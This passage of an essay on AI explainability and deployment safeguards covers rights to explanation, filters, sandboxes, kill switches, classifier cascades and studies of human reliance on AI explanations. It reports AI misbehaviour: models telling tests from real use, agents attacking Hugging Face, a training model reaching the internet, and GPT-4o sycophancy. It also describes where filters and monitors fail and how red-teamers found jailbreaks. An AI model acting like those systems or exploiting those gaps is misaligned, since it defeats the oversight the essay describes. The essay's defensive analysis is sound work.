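A weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a drug trial measures what happens to people who take the drug, whereas developers often test a model only against existing records. The pneumonia networks did well on such a test, but using them could still have sent asthma patients home. Hackstadt gives another example, a commercial sepsis-prediction model that relied on signs that doctors already suspected the condition, such as an order for a diagnostic test, so it could score well while giving doctors little new information.

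The argument from medicine therefore covers only models that someone has tested for their intended use, and few developers can claim to have done that just because their model has a good AUC. If doctors understand a readable model better, it may also help patients more than a slightly more accurate one that they misread.

### Human decisions are opaque too

Another reply to the demand for explanations is that people don't meet it themselves. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. An applicant's clothes may sway a loan officer within seconds, and the officer may afterwards sincerely give a respectable financial reason. A judge who has settled on a fair result may search for precedents to support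 it. When people explain themselves, they mention a few beliefs and aims and leave out what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of automated decisions should aim for the same level. They support some right to an explanation but doubt that it should extend to a system's inner workings.

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (research reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

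Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects Zerilli and colleagues' argument that opaque AI systems need not be more transparent because they are already at least as transparent as human decision-makers. Even someone who accepts this comparison with loan officers and judges could doubt that the conclusion follows. Both the people and the software might need to improve, and the software may be easier to improve. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard and identify two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

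Scale is one reason to treat a faulty model differently from a prejudiced loan officer. The officer harms the applicants who reach her desk, and a colleague might decide differently, while the model can repeat the same mistake in every branch of the bank. But a bank can also run thousands of test applications through a model in an afternoon, which it can't do with a loan officer. Both are reasons to test models thoroughly, at least as much as they are reasons to explain single decisions.

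The double-standard argument also doesn't show that an opaque decision is acceptable. If a bank's staff unfairly refuse people for reasons they can't explain, a model that does the same is no better.

### When fairness requires giving reasons

The argument from medicine applies to decisions that people judge mainly by their results. A patient with an infection mostly wants the drug that cures it. Someone who loses a job, a benefit or her liberty may also object that nobody explained the decision or let her respond to it.

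Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this complaint to argue for a moral right to explanation. She bases the right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, being able to plan around them and being able to challenge mistaken or unfair decisions. The right applies to institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid. It doesn't depend on what the law grants. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) warns that legal duties to explain could become mere "box-ticking".

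One of Vredenburgh's cases is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used its results in deciding whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Teachers would have had no way to check the model's results even if it had been right about all of them.

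Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that auditors can look for unfairness on everyone's behalf. Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency that handles such cases. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and if they knew only that they had scored "red", they wouldn't know what the test was supposed to measure or why an employer thought it relevant, so they would have little idea what to object to.

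The loan case supports her. Suppose again that the missed payments on the applicant's file belong to someone with the same name. The bank's monthly comparison of districts won't reveal this, because one wrong file barely changes an average. The attribution might, because it shows the applicant that missed payments added 0.11 to her predicted risk, and she knows she has never missed one. The affected person is often best placed to notice errors in their own data, but only if they learn what the decision relied on.

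However, a person affected by a decision sometimes needs something other than an account of the model. Vredenburgh asks institutions to give people the relevant rules in general terms and the main reasons for thinking them appropriate. She also wants them to describe what generally leads to good outcomes, such as repaying a loan, so that people can plan. She does not require the detailed history of each decision, partly because producing it would cost too much. Martens and colleagues also distinguish between asking why the system denied someone credit and asking why that person is not creditworthy. An attribution addresses only the first question.

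Australia's automated search for welfare overpayments shows how useful it can be to know a simple rule. The system spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. Someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. The system would assign her $1,000 in every fortnight and conclude that she had claimed while earning. Once she knows the rule, she can see the mistake and prove it with her payslips. She doesn't need the program's code, and a printout of the calculation without the reason for averaging might only confuse her.

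Much of what Vredenburgh asks for is therefore close to justification, meaning a rule and reasons why it is a good one. On her argument, people have a claim to hear the institution's case and answer it, but explaining a bad case doesn't make it a good one. Even if the Australian government had told every recipient how it averaged incomes, its demands for money they didn't owe would have been just as wrong. The bank can send the applicant an accurate attribution, listen to her appeal and still refuse to correct her file.

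So reasons can be necessary for a fair decision without being sufficient. If Vredenburgh is right, opaque models are unacceptable for some decisions however well they perform, and the comparison with aspirin does not hold for those decisions. The original conclusion still holds, because it was only that an explanation is not enough. Philosophers also dispute how often reasons are necessary. *No right to an explanation* argues that, in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists.

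Many harmful outputs fall outside this dispute. When a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a weapon, the people in danger have no decision to appeal, and a perfect explanation of why the model answered would make them safer only if somebody used it to prevent similar answers.

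## The case for monitoring, filters and guardrails in deployment

When a chatbot tells someone how to make a weapon, the instructions are equally dangerous whether the model misread the request, learned from bad examples or had a hidden aim. People who put deployment safeguards first argue that because AI systems harm people through what they write and do, developers and operators should check those outputs and actions, block the dangerous ones and limit what the systems can reach. These safeguards work the same way whatever the cause, and nobody has to wait for interpretability research to succeed before using them.

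Doubts about testing strengthen the case for monitoring in deployment. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. Amodei concludes from a similar worry that developers need to look inside models. Developers can also respond by monitoring models after release, while someone can still step in.

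### Safe use instead of safe AI

Safety engineers usually try to build systems that stay safe when one part fails. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply this to AI. They contrast "safe AI", a model that people can trust, with "safe use of AI", and think developers pay too much attention to the first. Since nobody knows exactly how a machine-learning component works, they want engineers to treat it as an untrusted black box and have something else check it while the system runs.

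Suppose a self-driving car's model plans a route through traffic, and a separate program brakes whenever an obstacle comes within stopping distance. That distance is roughly v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a is how hard it can brake. The stopping distance is 14 metres at a speed of 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared. The program can apply this rule without an explanation of why the model failed to detect a pedestrian.

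But the program needs to know where the pedestrian is, and software that recognises objects usually relies on AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may contain AI if it differs enough from the main system not to fail in the same situations. They also want engineers to work out from the system's purpose what could go wrong and how bad it would be, then arrange the parts so that no single failure causes an accident.

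A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to check than a car. A car has a short list of things it must not do, but people use chatbots for almost any task, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this makes correct behaviour difficult to specify or check. Some of the harm comes from a model doing exactly what a malicious user asked. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend external checks, and say that the checkers should be "demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor. Few developers could show that today for a filter that has to judge any text a user might write.

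Bloomfield and Rushby say that testing is not enough and that engineers need to understand how a system works and how it fails. They mean the whole system, including its guards, whereas Amodei wants developers to understand the model itself.

### One request and its safeguards

Suppose the manager of a grain store asks an AI agent to find a fumigant that kills beetles, work out how much the building needs and order it.

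An input filter reads the request before the model answers. It has to distinguish an ordinary question about a poisonous gas, which it should let through, from an attempt to make a weapon. Careful filters are slow and need a lot of computation, so developers often put a quick one in front. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a fast classifier recognises requests on sensitive topics and sends only those to a check that needs more computation. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes runs its slower check in parallel to avoid delaying the answer, so the user may read something dangerous before the check finishes.

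The model writes its answer next. Its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but the other safeguards don't depend on that training having worked. An output filter checks the answer. In some systems it does this while the model is still writing, and can cut the answer off partway through.

Once the agent starts to act, its permissions matter more than the filters. The operator might let it read suppliers' catalogues and fill a basket but not pay. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes limits of this kind for Codex, the company's programming agent. A sandbox restricts what a program can access while it runs. By default, commands that Codex runs can change most files in the user's project but can't use the network. This prevents them from uploading private data, whether by mistake or for some worse reason, but also from downloading software the task may need. OpenAI acknowledges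 that harmful actions are still possible. For example, Codex can read most of the user's other files, because ordinary programming tools depend on them.

The operator also logs the request, the answer and every action, so staff can later reconstruct what happened. Automatic monitors scan this record and pass suspicious cases to people. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors customers' use of its Astra model in this way whenever the model uses tools, which takes significant computing power. In the grain store, a person may also have to approve the order before the agent can pay.

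If something goes wrong, the operator can stop the system or return to an earlier version of the model, which is called a rollback. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central switch that OpenAI built for its research work. Each job has a number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After an order to stop, the job can receive output for at most another 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails, so the models can't keep running without it. OpenAI has other ways to withdraw the models that customers use.

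OpenAI relies on these layers to different degrees as a model moves towards release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists four kinds of protection: alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), sandboxing, safeguards that block outputs, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI concentrates on containing the model. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's training environments for its most advanced models no longer have access to the live internet. When employees begin to use a model, it may need access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring. After public release, the company also has to prevent misuse by customers.

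An agent with no outside access is fairly safe, but it can't do tasks such as ordering fumigant. As operators give agents more access to make them useful, sandboxes protect less, and operators have to rely more on the other layers of protection. OpenAI concluded from its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 that it could not rely on sandboxes alone.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

Filters look for harmful exchanges, which are very rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges with a chatbot are harmful, and a filter catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It stops 95 harmful exchanges but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

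If p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, c the share of these that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless exchanges that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Here the result is 0.9 per cent. If one exchange in a hundred were harmful, the same filter would give about 91 per cent. An operator therefore can't tell from a filter's accuracy alone how many of its flags will be false.

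A second filter can help by checking only what the first one flagged. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of the harmful exchanges it checks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the first filter | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Flagged by both filters | about 90 | about 100 |

Nearly half of the remaining flags are now correct. At three minutes per flag, staff would need less than ten hours to check them, down from about 500. However, the second filter misses about five harmful exchanges that the first had caught. That trade-off is worthwhile if the filters screen for insults, but if they screen for instructions for a weapon, an operator might prefer to block everything the first filter flags, even though this would frustrate 10,000 people.

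The same design makes good filters practical, because the filter that needs the most computation reads only a small part of the traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, in which a first step that needed little computation discarded most of the candidates.

Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse similarly reduced human work. In OpenAI's early tests, people had to review 48 per cent fewer images. The classifier found about as many abusive images as the old system, so each flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive.

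The two-filter calculation assumes that the filters make their mistakes independently, which may not be true, especially if developers trained both on similar examples. Any filter might flag a toxicology student's harmless question, for instance. If the second filter wrongly flagged 20 per cent, instead of 1 per cent, of the harmless exchanges that the first had wrongly flagged, about 2,000 false flags would remain, and only about 4 per cent of all flags would be correct. The filters can also miss the same harmful exchanges, since a request worded to look innocent may pass both. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby want guards that differ from each other and from the system they protect.

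Operators also find it hard to measure what their filters miss. They can check the flagged exchanges and count the false alarms, but about ten harmful exchanges remain among almost 10 million unreviewed ones. Staff who read 10,000 of those at random would most likely find none. Developers therefore estimate the misses by red-teaming, or asking people to try to defeat the safeguards.

### What Anthropic's filters achieved

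Anthropic has published detailed results for filters that guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written description of what the model may and may not help with.

The first version of the filters dates from 2025. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic tested it against 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Without the filters, 86 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 4.4 per cent with the filters. The filters raised refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic estimated the increase in computing from 1,000 real exchanges, by counting how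 much text the classifiers would have to read and write.

Cunningham and colleagues then tried three new designs. The first classifies each answer together with its request, whereas the 2025 version classified them separately. The second puts a smaller classifier in front of the main one. The third replaces the smaller classifier with a probe that reads the model's activations.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real requests refused |
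|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A "serious weakness" here is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. An answer counted as useful if it was at least half as detailed as one from an unprotected model.

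The reduction in computing follows from how much text each part processes. Suppose the main classifier uses 1 unit of computing per exchange. In the two-stage design, the smaller classifier uses about a third of a unit and checks every exchange, while the main one checks about a tenth of them, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The probe adds almost no computing, because the model computes its activations anyway, and it passes only 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the main classifier. The average is then about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. *Exstill* puts the overhead of the new system at about 1 per cent of the computing needed to run the model. It also notes that in any such arrangement, the better classifier never checks the exchanges that the first stage lets through.

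The probe also seems to help because it and the main classifier can partly make up for each other's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less with the main classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The final design uses a weighted average of the probe's score and the main classifier's.

Refusals fell from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but most of the improvement probably came from better training or different settings rather than the new designs. When Anthropic rebuilt the 2025 design for this comparison, the rebuilt version refused only 0.073 per cent of real requests.

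The evidence on protection is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final design over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. If they had found serious weaknesses at the same rate as in the rebuilt 2025 design, they would have found three or four. At the two-stage design's rate they would have found one or two, so the final design's advantage over that one could easily be luck. Nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight questions from the final design. Paid testers found no such method for the two-stage design either, but experts outside the paid programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's filters have clearly made misuse harder, but Cunningham and colleagues say that no defence is perfectly robust.

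### Watching what happens after release

Some failures come to light only after many people have used a system.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, give three reasons to keep measuring a system in use. Operators need to confirm that it works as expected, track outputs that nobody foresaw and discover what happens when people use it in new settings. Tests before release can't cover all of this, partly because a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. The report divides monitoring into six kinds:

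- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service runs consistently
- human factors, including how clear the system is to the people who use it
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with rules
- large-scale impacts on people

A sepsis model shows what monitoring can reveal. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Epic, which makes software for patient records, sold hospitals a model to warn doctors of it. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model when Wong and colleagues (2021) compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

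Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63, not far above chance. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients had sepsis. It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, of which only 12 per cent involved sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it correctly identified. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, and they were the ones an alarm could have helped most.

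The researchers needed only the model's scores and the hospital's records for this comparison, not Epic's formula. A doctor with an accurate explanation of each alarm would have known which vital signs had triggered it, but not that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Still, hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone published these results, and Epic could not have learned from the comparison alone how to improve it.

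OpenAI had a different kind of failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in its standard tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery.

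OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. It could do this before it fully understood the cause, but it needed to know the cause to avoid repeating the mistake. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to produce the flattery. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

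OpenAI monitored users' reactions throughout, but those reactions were a poor measure of whether the model was good for users, much as cost was a poor measure of illness for the hospital algorithm.

### What guardrails miss

A filter can only catch harms that someone has described. Anthropic's weapons filters, for example, would not have blocked flattering answers. User reports and permissions offer some protection against harms that filters miss. Users can report problems that no filter was built to detect, and permissions limit what a system can do without relying on a list of harms. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, whatever its reason for trying. But reports arrive only after some people have encountered the problem, and permissions do little about harmful advice.

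Filters also refuse legitimate requests, and the average refusal rate doesn't show which users are most affected. If a filter wrongly refused 0.05 per cent of all requests, and all those refusals fell on the 1 per cent of users who ask about chemistry or biology, those users would see 5 per cent of their requests refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. The second stage can clear many of these requests, and an operator could give approved laboratories looser filters, at the risk of approving the wrong people.

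Safeguards around a model don't protect anyone if a user can remove them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Bengio and colleagues report that malicious users can strip out such a model's safeguards or retrain it for harmful purposes, and that the developer can't recall copies once they are public. When they wrote, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. As a partial remedy, they describe removing dangerous material from the data before training. This can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards, but it may also remove useful knowledge from the model. Protection can also come from outside AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Explaining the model's outputs would not help here, because someone who has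 removed the safeguards wants the harmful output.

How well monitoring works depends on how quickly someone acts on an alarm. In September 2026 a model that OpenAI was training used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The response was quick for people, but software can do a lot in 18 minutes. For irreversible actions, such as sending money or deleting records, a limit set beforehand is safer than an alarm.

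Operators can make a pause the default response to an alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule for suspected breaches of its most important security limits. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. False alarms that staff can't resolve in time also interrupt work.

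Outsiders have had few chances to check how well such safeguards work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators access to its internal systems. One of them, METR, will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. This is only the first phase of the plan, so most evidence about OpenAI's monitors still comes from OpenAI.

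Some harms only become apparent across many outputs, so a filter that checks one exchange at a time will miss them. Each loan refusal may look reasonable even in the district where the bank's model overstates the risk, and one flattering answer from a chatbot does little damage compared with months of them. An outcome audit can eventually reveal the pattern in the loans, but for chatbots even the measurements are uncertain. Rao and colleagues report that operators still find it difficult to capture the feedback between people and AI systems, and that there is no agreed way to measure whether a system benefits its users.

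## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

When a bank employee reviews a model's refusal, or a doctor considers a model's diagnosis, safety depends on that person noticing when the model is wrong. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether explanations help with this. Most measured accuracy, the share of final decisions that were right, but accuracy can rise even when people miss more of the model's mistakes.

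Suppose a model answers yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 80. A user sees each answer and either accepts or reverses it.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 70 | 76 |
| Right outputs rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Right final decisions | 80 | 82 |

With explanations, the user makes two more right decisions but lets through 14 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. The explanations have made her readier to accept any output, and most of the outputs are right. If p is the share of outputs that are right, a the share of right outputs she accepts and o the share of wrong outputs she accepts, then:

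change in accuracy = p × (change in a) − (1 − p) × (change in o)

Here a rises by 7.5 percentage points and o by 20, so accuracy rises by 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 20 = 2 points. If the model were right in 95 per cent of cases, the same changes in a and o would raise accuracy by about 6 points. Over-reliance affects accuracy less as the model improves, so accuracy becomes a poorer measure of it.

These explanations prevent six wrong rejections and add four wrong acceptances, so they do more harm than good if a wrong acceptance is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrong rejection. For example, if a doctor rejects a model's correct advice to send a patient home, she wastes a hospital bed for a night, but if she accepts that advice when it is wrong, the patient may die.

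Users can also miss a model's mistake when the mistake is a missing alert. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system did not alert them. Explanations usually accompany an alert or a recommendation, so they do little to prevent errors of omission. For example, when Epic's sepsis model missed patients at Michigan, it produced no alert for an explanation to accompany.

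### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the broadest statistical summary of this research, combining 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, separate groups of people did the same task with different kinds of help, such as a model's prediction alone or a prediction with an explanation. Haag reports the results as standardised differences, meaning the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores.

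Most of the benefit of explained predictions comes from the predictions themselves. People who received explained predictions scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who worked without help, but only 0.09 higher than people who saw predictions without explanations. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained predictions does better than about 70 per cent of people working alone, but only about 54 per cent of people who see unexplained predictions.

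Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated the studies for weaknesses that could distort their results, such as unclear assignment of people to groups. Explanations added 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of distortion, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk. The low-risk result has a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.14, so it is consistent with either no effect or a modest benefit. Some people in the comparison groups saw how confident the model was, which may have reduced the measured benefit of explanations.

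The type of explanation made no significant difference. Attributions added 0.11 and similar past cases 0.07, while counterfactuals came out at −0.02.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles and found that explanations had an average added effect of 0.07, not significantly different from zero. It also estimated that the true effect in another study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations may help considerably in one task and do similar harm in another. Both summaries measure accuracy, not how many wrong outputs people accepted.

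Explanations are also supposed to help a person and a model do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the model alone by 0.23. Explanations made no significant difference to how well the combinations did.

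Whether the people or the model were better at the task mattered far more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people used the same interface for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the model 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the model 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. If so, human review will tend to work worst where the model outperforms the reviewers, which is also where an operator has most reason to use the model.

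*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, uses AI agents to find new experiments and add them to the analysis. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. The results are similar to the earlier ones. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. This time, though, the gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

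That is the most favourable pooled result for explanations, but it is weak evidence that they caused the gains. It compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. AI agents extracted nearly all the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

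### A readable model and two odd apartments

Individual experiments can show what pooled accuracy leaves out. One of the most carefully controlled studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested readable models. In its four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants used a model's help to estimate what apartments in New York had sold for.

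The model predicted an apartment's price by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding up the results. In the first experiment, some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some participants, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and eight for others. All the versions gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

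Participants first guessed what the model would predict for each apartment's price, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The first ten apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it in at least that sense. But on the ordinary apartments, where following the model would have helped, they followed it no more closely than other participants did. On the two odd apartments, people who could see a model's weights corrected its mistakes less than people who couldn't.

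The explanation was accurate, because the weights were the model's actual formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures had distracted people from the apartments. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a note that an apartment had an unusual combination of features. Among participants shown the note, those who saw the weights corrected the mistakes about as well as those who didn't see them.

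This weakens one argument for readable models, that the person using one can see when it has gone wrong. It doesn't refute the argument from the pneumonia case, where doctors who knew a great deal about the disease studied a whole model before anyone used it. The participants here were members of the public looking at one apartment after another. The successful remedy, a note about unusual inputs, was closer to monitoring than to explanation, because software can flag such inputs without explaining how the model reached its price.

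### More acceptance, right or wrong

Many earlier studies had found that explanations raised people's accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in nearly all of these studies the model was much more accurate than the people. In one, people spotted deceptive reviews 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent of the time with the model, while the model alone spotted them 87 per cent of the time. In that situation, anything that persuades people to agree with the model will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise when the model is wrong.

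Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words that had influenced the answer (for reviews) or a written argument (for logic questions).

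People and the model together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but showing explanations was not significantly better than showing the model's confidence. Explanations often raised participants' accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The pattern is the same as in the 100-case example, except that the participants' accuracy improved even less.

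A beer review from the experiment suggests how this happens. It began with praise and ended with criticism. If the model labelled it positive and highlighted only the words that supported this label, a reader could easily stop after the first sentence. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues also highlighted the words that supported the other answer, in a second colour. People then accepted fewer wrong answers than with one-sided highlighting, but they were no more accurate overall. In the main study, the researchers showed both sides only when the model's confidence was low. That seemed to move people's agreement with the model in the right direction, but not enough to improve their results significantly.

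Results on loans are more mixed. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people online to approve or reject eight loan requests. Attributions did not make their decisions more accurate than other kinds of help. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. People relied more on the model when it was right, so the gain does not show that counterfactuals help people reject wrong advice. Haag's average for counterfactuals is close to zero. Cau and Spano describe an earlier study of income predictions in which similar past cases improved people's accuracy only when the model was right, and attributions tended to make people rely on it more when it was wrong.

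### Clinicians and a biased model

Most participants in these experiments were not experts, and experts might be better at noticing a suspicious explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants). They read descriptions of patients with breathing failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the predictions they saw came from a model deliberately biased, for example, to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also received explanations, which were chest X-rays marked to show the areas that had influenced the model.

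| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without any model, which was 73 per cent. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 points, and adding explanations recovered only about two of those, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations could still help clinicians, since the margin of error includes a benefit of about seven points. But the result gives a hospital little reason to expect that marked X-rays will protect patients from a biased model.

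A doctor who sees from a marked X-ray that the model relied on the lower left lung still doesn't know what it found there. If she already suspects pneumonia, she may take the mark as confirmation. Romeo and Conti note that people tend to interpret information to fit what they already believe, which can lead them to rely too much on a model that agrees with them. In the 35 studies they reviewed, some explanations reinforced misplaced trust because they were too technical, and others because they were too simple. Less experienced professionals who knew little about AI were especially vulnerable.

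### Fluent reasons from language models

A language model can write reasons for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people to answer factual questions with a model's help, and varied whether its answers came with explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

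The effect of contradictions shows that people do read explanations and sometimes learn from them. But this protects them only if the model's mistakes are visible in the text. As models write more consistently, users may lose one of their best clues. Sources are more promising because users can check them, although a genuine source can still be irrelevant, as with Watson and the cancer drug.

The length of an explanation also misleads people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident in its answers even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People's judgements improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how sure the model was. A short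 phrase such as "I am not sure" may therefore help a user more than another paragraph of reasons, provided the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

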